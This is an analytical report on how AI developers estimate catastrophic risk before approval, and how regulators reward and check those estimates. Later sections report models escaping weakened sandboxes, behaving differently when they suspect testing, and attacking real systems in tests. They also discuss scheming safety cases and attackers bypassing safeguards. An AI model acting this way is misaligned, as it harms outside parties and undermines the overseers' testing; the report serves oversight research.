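A buyer can choose one supplier, sign a contract for the investigation and decide about the system afterwards, instead of paying several companies for estimates. In the model by Krähmer and Strausz, the supplier has a rough idea of its costs when it signs and can then pay to learn them exactly. The buyer does best by offering a menu of contracts. A supplier that is confident of low costs accepts a fixed price and must finish the project. A less confident one takes an option, which lets it investigate and then either complete the project at an agreed price or quit.

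A contractor's right to quit can be enough to make investigation worthwhile. Suppose a project will cost the contractor either 60 or 120, with equal probability, and the contractor can spend 5 to find out which. It has an option to complete the project for 100. If it completes the project without investigating, it makes 10 on average. If it investigates and quits when the cost is 120, it makes 15 on average after paying for the investigation. The buyer could charge 14 for this option and the contractor would still accept it and investigate.

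Paying the contractor in advance is riskier. If the buyer cannot see whether the contractor investigates, a company with no intention of finishing can sign, take the money and quit. Krähmer and Strausz therefore find that the advance payment cannot be positive in this case. A buyer that wants to pay for an investigation needs some proof of the work, such as complete test records.

They trace the excessive checking for cost overruns, mentioned earlier, to the contractor's private knowledge of its costs. A contractor with low costs can pretend they are higher, so the buyer has to leave it some profit to prevent this. This profit is smaller if the buyer cancels more of the expensive projects, so the buyer overvalues investigations that lead to cancellation and undervalues those that could rescue a doubtful project. If the same bias carried over to AI safety, it would reduce false approvals but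 also keep out some useful systems.

The model has to be changed before it applies to safety, because its contractor quits when finishing the project would lose it money. An AI supplier may discover that its system could harm other people and still lose nothing by finishing, so the buyer must be able to see the evidence and end the project itself. For example, a health agency could pay one supplier $1 million to study how often its system misses emergencies, then decide whether to buy it. This would cost much less than four studies by four bidders. But if the study found too many missed emergencies, the agency would have no other supplier ready and might be tempted to excuse the result. Paying two suppliers would cost $2 million and give the agency an alternative.

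*Precontractual Investigation and Sequential Screening* (Terstiege, 2013) reviews the case for and against investigating before signing. Crémer and Khalil (1992) showed that a buyer dealing with one contractor does better if the contractor has no incentive to investigate first. An informed contractor turns down terms that would lose it money, and in their model it would learn its costs for free after signing anyway. Compte and Jehiel (2008) found that a buyer may want early investigation if several contractors compete, because it helps identify the right one. Terstiege found that early investigation can benefit the buyer even with one contractor, if it leaves some uncertainty. The buyer can then ask the contractor to choose its terms before it knows its exact costs, which makes it harder for the contractor to profit by misreporting them.

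Crémer and Khalil's argument for waiting is weak for AI risk. A builder that skips the early survey will learn about the soil when it digs, but a developer that skips a study of cyberattacks may learn about the danger only when an attack happens. Their result also concerns the buyer's profit and doesn't account for harm to other people.

In *Auction Design with Private Priors and Costly Learning*, Ozbek (2026) considers auctions in which the seller decides what each bidder may investigate before making a final offer. Company sales often work this way. In the 2024 sale of the financial firm AssetMark, five bidders reached the second round and got access to a detailed data room. In one of Ozbek's examples, the seller earns more by considering each bidder's cost of learning. A government could likewise shortlist a few AI suppliers and ask for the most thorough studies from those that can do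 them cheaply. Ozbek assumes that bidders investigate exactly what they are assigned and learn nothing from other sources. A government could not easily ensure this.

### Rewarding the safer developer

Bornstein and colleagues try to solve the problem of developers stopping at the minimum by making them compete on safety. Their auction has four steps:

1. The regulator announces a minimum safety score and a reward, such as a tax credit or faster approval.
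2. Each developer decides how much to spend on safety and submits its model.
3. The regulator rejects models below the minimum and approves the rest.
4. It pairs the approved models at random, and the safer model in each pair earns the reward.

Both models in a pair may go on sale, so a developer that loses the comparison still has its approval. Developers do not know how much their rivals value the reward. If *p* is the cost of reaching the minimum, *v* is what the reward is worth to a developer and *F*(*z*) is the share of rivals that value it at less than *z*, the developer's best spending is

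*p* + *v* *F*(*v*) − ∫₀ᵛ *F*(*z*) d*z*.

For example, suppose developers' valuations of the reward are spread evenly between zero and $10 million. A developer that values it at $8 million spends $3.2 million more than the minimum requires. This gives it an 80% chance of winning, so its expected reward is worth $6.4 million.

In simulations, the auction raised spending on safety by up to 20% and participation by up to 15%, compared with a bare threshold. These results depend on assumed distributions of how much developers value approval and the reward. Bornstein and colleagues also assume that one score can measure safety, that developers and the regulator test on the same kind of data, and that a higher score always costs more. They checked the last assumption on image classifiers. As they raised the share of training images from a minority group from 5% to 50%, a measure of unfairness between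 groups fell from 22.6 to 9.4. This supports the assumption for one kind of fairness, but not for the risk of a billion-dollar cyberattack.

A single combined score would avoid the problem that Singh and colleagues identified with separate criteria, but it would also let a developer offset a dangerous result in biology with an excellent one in privacy. For severe harms, the regulator should therefore keep a separate minimum for each danger and use the combined score only for the extra reward.

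The auction rewards developers for making safer models but not for learning more about their risks. A developer could win by training its model to do well on the regulator's test without examining any other danger. To encourage investigation, the regulator could reward the more informative risk estimate, even if it reveals a fault. But it would then have to judge the quality of the evidence, and its reviewers might disagree.

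*Strategic design under uncertain evaluations* (Takahashi, 2018) studied this problem in design-build auctions. Reviewers often gave the same design very different scores, and contractors told Takahashi the uncertainty was a substantial concern. Uncertain scores reduce the advantage of a better design. Takahashi found that this raised the expected price of design quality. For an AI developer competing for a $10 million reward, a better study that raises its chance of winning from 50% to 90% is worth $4 million. If inconsistent reviewers mean the study raises that chance only to 60%, it is worth $1 million. Published scoring guidance and several reviewers for each estimate would probably help more than a larger reward.

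### Shared tests, tax credits and government purchases

Governments can also make investigation cheaper. This works best for studies that help many developers. In the earlier example, a study cost 50 and was worth 20 to each of five developers. A government could commission that study and charge each developer 10, leaving all of them better off. Public bodies can test on this scale. Bornstein and colleagues cite a report by Britain's AI Security Institute that draws on two years of evaluations of more than 30 frontier models. Shared tests should cover only common hazards, so that each developer keeps testing for the hazards specific to its own system.

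*Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) proposes a tax credit for safety research, modelled on the American Orphan Drug Act of 1983. That Act rewarded companies for developing treatments for rare diseases and was followed by hundreds of approvals. Arbel argues that a credit can change how even a rich company divides its resources. He notes that OpenAI promised a safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured, but later left the team with only 1% to 2%.

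A credit for investigating risk would probably have a smaller effect. In the worked example of a danger that nobody can repair, the developer investigates before an otherwise untested release if it bears more than 12.5% of the harm. A credit for half the cost of the investigation lowers this threshold to 11.25%, and a credit for the full cost lowers it only to 10%. Neither credit addresses the developer's main worry, which is finding a danger and losing a release worth 100. Credits work better for faults that the developer can fix. When a repair costs 20, a credit for the full cost of the investigation lowers the threshold from 4.5% to 2%.

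Safety research is also hard to distinguish from ordinary product development, since more capable models often score better on safety tests. Arbel would use audits to separate the two, and doubts that companies would design elaborate schemes to misuse a modest credit. But a company would not need an elaborate scheme to relabel work it already planned to do. A credit limited to pre-award investigations would be easier to audit, because the authority could ask to see each report. Tsoy found that subsidies raise safety investment and profits, but at a cost to public funds.

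Governments can also use their existing purchasing to reward developers for investigating risk. Arbel suggests priority in federal purchasing for companies that lead on safety, and a tax credit for customers who buy certified systems. If a contract would bring a profit of 20 and a preference raises a bidder's chance of winning it from 25% to 40%, the preference is worth 3 to the bidder, less than the 5 that a good estimate costs. If two agencies offer the same preference on such contracts and accept the same estimate, the preferences are worth 6 together and the bidder will pay for the estimate. Agencies would therefore get better estimates if they agreed on common evidence requirements.

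### Small firms and delay

A required investigation that costs 5 is a minor expense for a developer with a release worth 100, but it can keep a small firm out of the market. Suppose a small firm would earn 6 from its product, its customers would gain another 10, and there is a one in five chance that the product is too dangerous to sell. The firm would lose 0.2 on average if it investigated, so it drops the product. Society then loses an average benefit of 7.8, after subtracting the cost of the investigation. A subsidy of 1 would keep the firm in the market. The federal highway rule gives a similar reason for stipends, which is to keep smaller companies from being at a disadvantage.

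Another answer is to require less evidence from small firms. This is sensible if their systems can do less harm. REACH requires fewer tests for smaller quantities of a chemical on a similar assumption. But a company with ten employees might release a model that helps people make biological weapons. Exemptions should therefore depend on what a system can do and how people will use it, while subsidies should depend on the firm's revenue. A small firm with a dangerous model would still have to investigate, but the public would pay some of the cost.

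The objection about delay is stronger for systems that could do a lot of good. Suppose that in the original worked example, the delay from investigating reduces the value of a safe release from 100 to 70. Society then gains 51 on average if the developer investigates. If a dangerous model would do 1,000 of harm, releasing the model untested loses society 100 on average, so the delay is worthwhile. If it would do only 200 of harm, an untested release gains society 60 on average, so society does better without the investigation. An authority that demands the same evidence for a scheduling assistant as for a frontier model will therefore do harm by delaying the assistant.

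Developers can avoid some of the delay by starting their investigations during training, but they will do so only if they know early what evidence the authority will want. The authority can also review the best-documented applications first. A developer that gains $10 million from each month of earlier release could then justify spending $15 million on an investigation that gets its application reviewed two months sooner.

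## How an estimate is produced

Developers have no agreed method for estimating their models' risk. The EU's code of practice calls for "state of the art" risk modelling without defining it, and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* reports no consensus on what the state of the art is. Most proposals still put the work in roughly the same order, from deciding what the estimate covers to stating what would overturn it.

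### What the estimate covers

The developer first specifies the system, its use and the period the estimate covers. The system includes the model's tools and instructions, which can change what the model is able to do. A model that cannot break into a network from a chat window might do so with a program that lets it run commands and retry. Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case whose scope also states how people access the model and which safeguards are running. That case lapses if the developer trains the model further using more than 10% of the original computing power.

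A company that builds on somebody else's model has less control over the scope, because the provider may update the model without notice, as *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* points out. The supplier of the system that passes on urgent patient messages could measure the system's rate of missed emergencies in March and be running a different model by June. The supplier's estimate should therefore name the model version and expire when that version changes.

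### How harm could happen

Next, the developer lists the ways the system could cause harm. Feakins and colleagues stress that safety engineers always start with hazards and base their tests and arguments on that list. Nuclear engineers draw two kinds of diagram for this. A fault tree starts from an accident and works back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. An event tree starts from one failure and traces what could happen next. An American study of reactor safety first used both on a large scale in 1975. These diagrams suit AI less well because they depend on engineers being able to specify in advance how a system might fail.

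SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, has published the most detailed attempt to adapt these methods to AI. It set out the general approach in one paper and applied it to cyberattacks in another, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025). For the cyberattack paper, the researchers combined types of attacker, from hobbyists to the most capable states, with types of target and methods of attack. They then removed combinations that were unrealistic, nearly identical to others or unlikely to benefit from AI, and favoured kinds of attack that had been common in the past. This left nine scenarios, including phishing by hobbyists, ransomware attacks on small companies and sabotage of large infrastructure.

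Any harm missing from the list counts as zero in the estimate. Favouring familiar attacks makes it easier to find data, but it can leave out attacks that only AI makes possible. Murray and colleagues concede that their method cannot handle entirely new threats, and that it is hard to estimate a change in total cyber risk from narrow scenarios. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks.

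### The acceptance criterion

A developer should choose its acceptance criterion before it sees the test results, or it can pick one that the model happens to meet. SaferAI's *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) cites an example from aviation. American rules require that failures which would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely occur less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flight.

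AI companies rarely define precisely how much risk they would accept. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 companies on this, and all of them scored below 25%. Many used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. Several measured their risk against their competitors' risk, which would let the whole industry lower its standards together.

Whoever sets a numerical criterion must also specify whether it applies to the best guess, the average or the pessimistic end of the estimated range. This choice can determine whether a model passes, as the worked example below shows.

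### Testing the model and its safeguards

Capability evaluations often produce a score on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks. SaferAI used two, Cybench and BountyBench. Cybench has 40 puzzles in the style of hacking competitions, each rated for difficulty by how long the fastest human team took to solve it. BountyBench has 40 real software vulnerabilities for a model to find, exploit or repair. In October 2025, the best scores SaferAI used were 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench. Neither benchmark tests whether a model can trick an employee into giving away a password.

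Such scores go out of date quickly. By November 2026, Claude Mythos 5.2 could rediscover 89.6% of 1,829 known vulnerabilities in Anthropic's own test, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The tests differ too much to compare directly, but an estimate based on the 2025 scores would clearly be of little use for a current model. A benchmark also cannot measure further improvement once a model solves every task in it.

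The developer must then judge how much its safeguards reduce the risk. These include filters that block dangerous requests and monitoring that detects misuse. SaferAI leaves safeguards out of its cyber models and assumes that attackers can use all of the AI's capabilities. Murray and colleagues suggest multiplying the risk by the chance that an attacker gets past the safeguards.

The chance that an attacker bypasses a safeguard depends on how many times they try. Bengio and colleagues report that sophisticated attackers could bypass safeguards about half of the time when they had ten attempts. If the attempts are independent, this corresponds to a safeguard that blocks 93% of single attempts. A developer that tests each attack once could therefore truthfully report that its safeguard blocks 93% of attacks, even though about half of the attackers who try ten times would get through.

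### Where the probabilities come from

To turn test results into a number, SaferAI splits each scenario into four quantities: the number of attackers, the attacks each one attempts in a year, the chance that an attack succeeds and the damage it does. An attack usually takes several steps, and the model treats it as successful only if every step succeeds:

P(success) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × P(step 3, given step 2) × ...

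The steps come from a standard catalogue of 14 things attackers try to do, such as getting into a network and moving around inside it. The researchers first estimate every quantity for a world without useful AI, using data from police, government agencies and security companies. They then estimate how much AI changes each quantity, and the difference between the two results is the risk that AI adds.

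The first stage can use real incidents, although attackers seldom publish their failures and victims often keep quiet. For the second stage, no data connect benchmark scores to success in real attacks, so the researchers approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, nine of whom took part. For ransomware attacks on small companies, each expert estimated ten quantities at each of five levels of AI ability on the relevant benchmark, so each made 50 estimates. Each estimate included a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and the expert's confidence that the truth lay between the two extremes. The experts then discussed their disagreements in an online workshop and estimated everything again. This is a version of the Delphi method, and the nuclear industry has long used similar expert estimates.

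The nine experts disagreed a lot, especially about quantities such as the number of attackers. Their probability estimates varied less, perhaps only because probabilities cannot exceed 100%. Some experts whose answers were far from the group's gave suitably wide ranges, while others stayed confident. One expert's estimate was a third of the figure for a world without AI, apparently because they had overlooked that figure.

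Estimates of the risk from biological weapons depend even more on expert opinion, because there are few past attacks to learn from. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) recommends panels that include specialists in biological weapons and biodefence as well as people who can interpret benchmark scores.

Experts are scarce, so SaferAI used a language model to make the estimates for the other eight cyber scenarios. It asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different specialists. On the ransomware scenario, where human estimates were available for comparison, the model's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average. But its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower, and the resulting increase in total risk could be less than a tenth as large. *Scalable Delphi* (2026), which proposes a stricter way to evaluate simulated panels, mentions an earlier study in which such panels'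 ratings correlated only moderately with human ratings. A developer seeking an award would have reason to prefer a simulated panel, which is cheaper and, on this evidence, gives a lower estimate of risk. An authority should therefore ask for a human panel on at least the most important steps.

In SaferAI's models, the AI of late 2025 raised the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They think the numbers are still worth publishing because experts can use them to see exactly where they disagree.

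### A worked example

The imaginary developer described earlier estimated a 1 in 2,000 chance that its model would enable a cyberattack costing more than $1 billion in the first year. It might have reached that figure as follows. Suppose that ten groups a year would attempt a very large attack with the model's help but could not attempt one without it, and that the safeguards stop half of them. Each range below has a 90% chance of containing the true value.

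| Step | Best guess | Range | Main source | Share of the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Attempts per year that get past the safeguards | 5 | 2.5 to 10 | Incident data and safeguard tests | 9% |
| 2. Chance that an attempt succeeds | 1% | 0.5% to 2% | Benchmark scores, interpreted by experts | 9% |
| 3. Chance that a successful attack costs more than $1 billion | 1% | 0.125% to 8% | Past losses and expert opinion | 82% |
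| Chance of such an attack in the first year | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 200 | Steps 1 to 3 multiplied | 100% |

The best guess is 5 × 1% × 1%, or 1 in 2,000. Multiplying the three lowest values gives 1 in 64,000, and multiplying the three highest gives 1 in 63, but all three guesses are unlikely to be that far wrong in the same direction. SaferAI therefore uses Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer picks a value from each range at random, multiplies them, and repeats this thousands of times. If the three errors are independent and lognormal (their logarithms follow a bell curve), 90% of the results fall between about 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 200. If the errors tend to be in the same direction, perhaps because the experts underrate the model at every step, the true range is wider.

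Step 3 accounts for 82% of the uncertainty, measured by the variance of the logarithms. Learning the exact chance that an attempt succeeds would narrow the final range only to between 1 in 18,000 and 1 in 220, while making step 3 as certain as the other two steps would narrow it to between 1 in 6,600 and 1 in 600. Capability evaluations mainly inform step 2, so a developer could spend its whole budget on testing the model and barely improve the estimate. A study of how past attacks spread from company to company would help much more. The largest source of uncertainty will differ from case to case. In SaferAI's own models, all four main quantities contributed about equally.

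The developer's acceptance criterion was 1 in 1,000. Its best guess of 1 in 2,000 meets this, but the average of the simulated results, about 1 in 750, does not, because a few very bad results pull the average up. The true risk also has a 31% chance of being above 1 in 1,000.

If the authority applies the criterion only to the best guess, the developer already passes and has no reason to pay for the study of past attacks. If the authority applies it to the average, the developer fails. Reducing the uncertainty in step 3 without changing its best guess would lower the average to about 1 in 1,500, so the study could win the developer the award. Applying the criterion to the average therefore rewards a developer for reducing its uncertainty.

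### A short safety case

When the steps are too uncertain for useful numbers, the developer can combine its evidence into an argument. The earlier safety case argued that the imaginary developer's model lacks the skills for a billion-dollar attack. In more detail, it might read:

1. An attack this large requires somebody to move through a big, defended network without being noticed. *Evidence:* investigations of past attacks.
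2. The model cannot do this or guide an unskilled person through it. *Evidence:* the model failed on all 20 test networks, with good tools and several days for each, and outside testers had no more success.
3. Better tools and prompts will not give it this ability within a year. *Evidence:* a forecast based on how earlier models improved after release.

In the second part, the developer uses test results to support the claim that the model cannot get through real networks. The tests show only that it did not get through 20 artificial ones, so the developer must also argue that the test networks were no harder than real targets, that the testers brought out the model's full ability, and that the model was trying.

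Even then, 20 failures are weak evidence. A model that could get through 14% of such networks would still have a 5% chance of failing on all 20.

Feakins and colleagues found the same shortcut in a published safety case template for AI. The template gives evidence for the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" but no argument connecting the evidence to the claim, so a reviewer cannot see which assumptions the conclusion depends on.

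Confidence in the whole safety case is also lower than confidence in any one of its claims. If the developer is 90% confident in each of the three claims and they are independent, it can be only 73% confident that all three are true. Murray and colleagues note that a developer therefore needs extremely high confidence in every claim the case depends on.

Once a model has the dangerous ability, the developer can no longer use this kind of argument. It must instead show that its safeguards work or that the model will not use the ability to cause harm.

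### What would overturn the estimate

The developer should finish by saying which findings would make it withdraw the estimate, as the EU's Model Report requires. For this safety case, it could name three:

- the model, or a similar one, gets through any of the test networks;
- an attacker causes a billion-dollar loss without moving through a large network;
- new tools improve the model's scores by more than the forecast allowed.

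Such a list takes little effort to write, and it is easier to check if it includes numbers. If a developer predicts that AI will multiply the damage from an attack by ten and losses do not rise, everyone can see that the prediction was wrong.

### What Anthropic's risk reports contain

Anthropic has published a series of risk reports. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues' *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025) was a trial run, published with an internal review and an outside one by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It covered misalignment, in which a model pursues aims that its developer did not intend, and put the risk of a misaligned model contributing to a catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic published its first full risk report under its current safety policy in February 2026. Anthropic reported that spring that the overall risk from Claude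 Mythos Preview was very low but higher than for earlier models. It also disclosed errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes, and said that this standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable models.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) resembles a safety case. Its section on misalignment argues for eight claims over about 60 pages, excluding the appendix. Some are about the models, such as the claim that they are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. Others are about protection, such as the claim that monitoring and other measures would probably prevent a catastrophe. The seventh claim is that Anthropic has considered enough of the ways harm could happen, which is hard to establish for any list of hazards.

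The third claim is that the models are "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that affects all their behaviour and has gone unnoticed. Anthropic gives four reasons: its experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, how these models were trained, and an assessment of how they behave. It says each reason on its own shows only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Several moderate reasons can together make a strong case if they are independent. But a model that was good at hiding its aims could mislead the behavioural assessment, and earlier models could have done the same, so the first and last reasons might fail together.

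Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, gives more recent conclusions:

- *Biological and chemical weapons:* the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. It cannot replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one, although Anthropic holds this view "with some uncertainty".
- *Automated AI research:* the risk is low, because the model remains well below the company's own researchers and engineers.
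- *Misalignment:* the risk of catastrophic harm is low, where Anthropic had previously called it very low. It raised the rating after models behaved badly in cybersecurity evaluations.

The first conclusion means that Anthropic can no longer argue that its model lacks the ability to help with known weapons, so it has to rely on safeguards. The third conclusion shows that the company will revise a rating upwards, but nobody outside the company can tell whether "low" means twice the earlier risk or a hundred times. The card's summary says the model has the strongest cyber capabilities of any Anthropic had released, but it gives no level of risk for cyberattacks. A regulator worried about a billion-dollar attack would have to estimate the risk from test scores and descriptions of safeguards.

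A second kind of report compares several companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It is narrower than Anthropic's own reports because it covers only misalignment in internal use. But one outside organisation assessed all four companies over the same month, so the results are easier to compare than those of four reports in which each company chose its own questions.

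The companies base their own reports on frameworks that vary widely in quality. Stelling and colleagues scored Anthropic's highest, at 34%, and Cohere's lowest, at 8%. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both begun to include safety cases in their frameworks. In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each released models with stronger safeguards because they could not rule out, from their tests, that the models would help somebody make a biological weapon. Adding safeguards in this way is reasonable when the size of a risk is unknown.

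### Time and cost

No developer appears to have published what a risk report costs or how much staff time it takes. The pilot report lists four authors and two internal reviewers but not the hours they spent on it. Murray and colleagues say that expert estimates for a single scenario take "weeks or months" and that the experts' time costs money, but they give no figure for the cost.

If nine experts each make 50 estimates twice, they produce 900 estimates. At ten minutes per estimate and $200 an hour, their time would cost roughly $30,000 for one scenario and $270,000 for nine. These figures exclude the researchers' own work, which would add to the cost. They also exclude the savings from a shortcut SaferAI took, which was to skip steps that attackers already complete at least 85% of the time.

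These sums are small for a company whose release is worth $100 million. Delay could cost far more, since waiting two months for the experts would cost $20 million at the earlier figure of $10 million a month.

SaferAI's method can avoid most of this delay. The experts estimate the risk at several levels of ability, including levels that no model has reached. A developer could pay for these estimates while it is still training the model, then enter the model's benchmark scores when the model is ready and have a first result the same day. Developers can also update an old assessment, which saves work but carries forward any mistake in the original. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic did this for misalignment risk in its November system card.

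### What nobody can estimate well yet

**Rare catastrophes.** If a kind of catastrophe has not happened in 20 years, its yearly chance could still be as high as 14%, by the same arithmetic as for the 20 test networks. That is more than a million times the one-in-ten-million chance that Buhl and colleagues use as an illustration. Expert opinion does not make up for the lack of data, because people find it hard to judge extreme events intuitively. Murray and colleagues warn that rare, enormous losses may make up a large part of the expected damage, and recommend modelling them separately.

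**Models that recognise tests.** Anthropic gave Mythos 5.2 more than 1,800 tasks in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosed test environment. The model used passwords or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. But Mythos 5.2 and its twin, Fable 5.2, also suspected that they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict, Help Net Security reports. If a model suspected a test in 80% of tasks and always behaved well in those, an overall failure rate of 3.1% would mean that it failed in more than 15% of the remaining tasks.

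A model that suspects it is being tested can also behave worse. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a British government test in July 2026, and that its reasoning often treated real targets as simulated. A developer therefore cannot correct its test results by assuming that models always behave better in tests. Anthropic also relies on monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts, outside tests and research into how the models work internally.

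An estimate can become outdated after release as customers connect the AI model to new tools, criminals change their methods and defenders respond. For example, one ransomware group used to steal and encrypt its victims' files but now increasingly only steals them, which changes both the steps in an attack and the damage. SaferAI's risk models assume that defences stay the same, so they may overstate the risk if companies use AI to protect themselves. Nobody knows how quickly companies will do so. The only practical answer is to make estimates expire after a fixed period or a large change in how people use the AI model, and to require new ones.

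### Harm caused by the tests

Realistic tests can hurt people outside the laboratory. Kumari lists several cases in which testing environments failed to contain the models, including an OpenAI evaluation that affected Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Britain's AI Security Institute ran its test with internet access on and Anthropic's safeguards off. Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Anthropic found four more incidents in its own evaluations, where the models had been told they had no internet access but a configuration error had connected them. The company searched about 481 million transcripts for other incidents, according to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

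The British institute no longer gives models internet access by default in its cyber tests. This protects outsiders but makes the tests less realistic, so the results leave more uncertainty about what a model would do on the open internet. An authority that demands realistic evidence should therefore specify how developers must contain their tests, and allow them the time and money to do so.

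## How an estimate is checked before the decision

A checker can examine a pre-award estimate in six ways. Some need only the developer's document, while others need access to the model, the company's records or its staff.

| What the checker does | Access it needs | Errors it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the argument | The full risk estimate or safety case | Undefined terms, missing steps, conclusions stronger than the evidence |
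| Searches for missing hazards | A description of the system, its users and its safeguards | Ways of causing harm that the developer left out |
| Repeats the developer's tests | The same model version, test materials and tools | Scoring mistakes, lucky results, invented results |
| Runs new tests | The model, with and without its safeguards | Tests that were too weak, or that the developer trained the model to pass |
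| Inspects records | Test logs, internal reviews and earlier drafts | Results left out, tests stopped early, criteria changed afterwards |
| Interviews staff | Employees who can speak freely | Doubts that nobody wrote down, official answers that staff know to be wrong |

A checker who uses only one method can easily miss a serious error. The imaginary developer argued that its model could not get through a large, defended network because it had failed on all 20 test networks. Suppose the developer had really tried 25 networks and left out the five that the model got through. A checker who repeated the 20 reported tests would see the same 20 failures and accept the estimate. Testing the model on ten new networks would probably expose the problem, since a model that gets through one network in five has an 89% chance of getting through at least one of ten. Reading the test logs would also expose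 it, and would take an afternoon. But if the developer had reported every test and had built networks much harder than real ones, the checker would find nothing wrong in the logs and would have to question the argument or design better tests.

### Reading the argument from outside

A team of six outsiders tried to check a safety case with little more than the published document. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, examined the case that Google DeepMind had published in 2025 for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It concerns scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims that its developer did not intend. The argument has two branches:

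- *What severe harm requires.* A scheming model would need both situational awareness, which is an understanding of its own circumstances, and the stealth of the most skilled humans. DeepMind supports this with published research and its own analysis of threats.
- *What the model lacks.* Gemini 2.5 Pro does not have both abilities. DeepMind supports this with tests on tasks that stand in for them.

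If severe harm requires both abilities, DeepMind only has to show that the model lacks one. This makes the second branch easier to prove, but the argument then depends heavily on the first. For example, if a model could do severe harm without stealth, showing that Gemini is bad at stealth would not show that it is safe.

Each reviewer spent about a day a week on the case for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. They first read it separately and wrote down their doubts, so that they wouldn't influence one another. Many of the problems they later reported were already on these lists, and the members with more experience of AI and safety cases spotted more of them. The team then used a method called Assurance 2.0, in which reviewers look for "defeaters", or specific reasons why a claim might be false. Two members took one branch each, went through every step of its logic, and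 then criticised each other's work. The team also listed ways the model could cause harm, read the research that DeepMind cited, and wrote three counter-cases against the argument.

The reviewers could not tell exactly what DeepMind was claiming. DeepMind argues in its safety case that the model could not cause severe harm but does not define severe harm, so the reviewers had to define it themselves as more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident. The case covers "internal deployment", which could mean use by DeepMind's own researchers or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, some of whom maintain software that billions of people use. DeepMind also does not specify whether the "model" includes the tools and long-term memory that staff might connect to it.

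The first branch assumes that people working under ordinary company oversight cannot cause severe harm, so a model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so. The reviewers responded with two accidents that involved no concealment. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and may have cost $2 billion or more in Britain alone. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the stock market in 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million.

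The CrowdStrike outage is a good counterexample to the claim as DeepMind worded it. Knight Capital's loss shows how ordinary controls can fail, but it was less than half of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. DeepMind could also reply that both were accidents, whereas its case is about models that scheme. That would be a fair defence of a narrower claim, but an authority would then need a separate argument that the model could not do severe damage by mistake.

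On the second branch, the reviewers thought the tests gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini performs poorly on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacks the tested abilities in real use. This was partly because DeepMind had not proved that the model performed as well as it could in the tests. The reviewers expressed these judgements in words because any probabilities they chose would have been too subjective.

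They recommend that reviewers ask a developer for:

- the decision that the safety case is meant to support;
- a definition of the harm it rules out, with reasons for accepting any lesser harm;
- a description of the system and of who will use it, where and under what oversight;
- the length of time the case will hold, and what would end it sooner;
- the parts of the argument that the developer considers weakest.

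They also advise reviewers to list the hazards themselves before they read the developer's list, because it is hard to notice what is missing from a list one has just read. If some evidence must stay secret, the developer should state that it exists, explain its role in the argument and, where possible, show it to trusted reviewers.

The reviewers had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified the main claim before they began and could comment on a draft near the end. The company may well have documents that they listed as missing. They could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on a release or had written it as research, and they judged it by the stricter standard that a release decision requires. They also praised the case as unusually explicit and attributed its gaps to the state of the field. They found reasons to doubt its argument but no evidence that Gemini was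 dangerous, because they did not test the model.

The reviewers spent part of their four person-months reconstructing information that DeepMind had not published. They note that with closer contact they could have rejected the case early and asked for what was missing. An award authority could do this in the first week, because it can withhold the licence.

### Checking with the developer's help

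METR has checked Anthropic's risk reports with much better access. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied the unredacted report, a draft of its internal review and sample data from its tests. METR also sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions that the report's argument depended on, and asked the company to confirm or deny each one.

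The checklist exposed an error that no reader of the public report could have found. METR asked whether training had put pressure on the model's written reasoning, which would make that reasoning less reliable evidence of what the model is doing. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. It investigated further only because METR asked for details, then found that the pressure might not have been negligible and revised parts of the report. There is no sign that anyone had lied.

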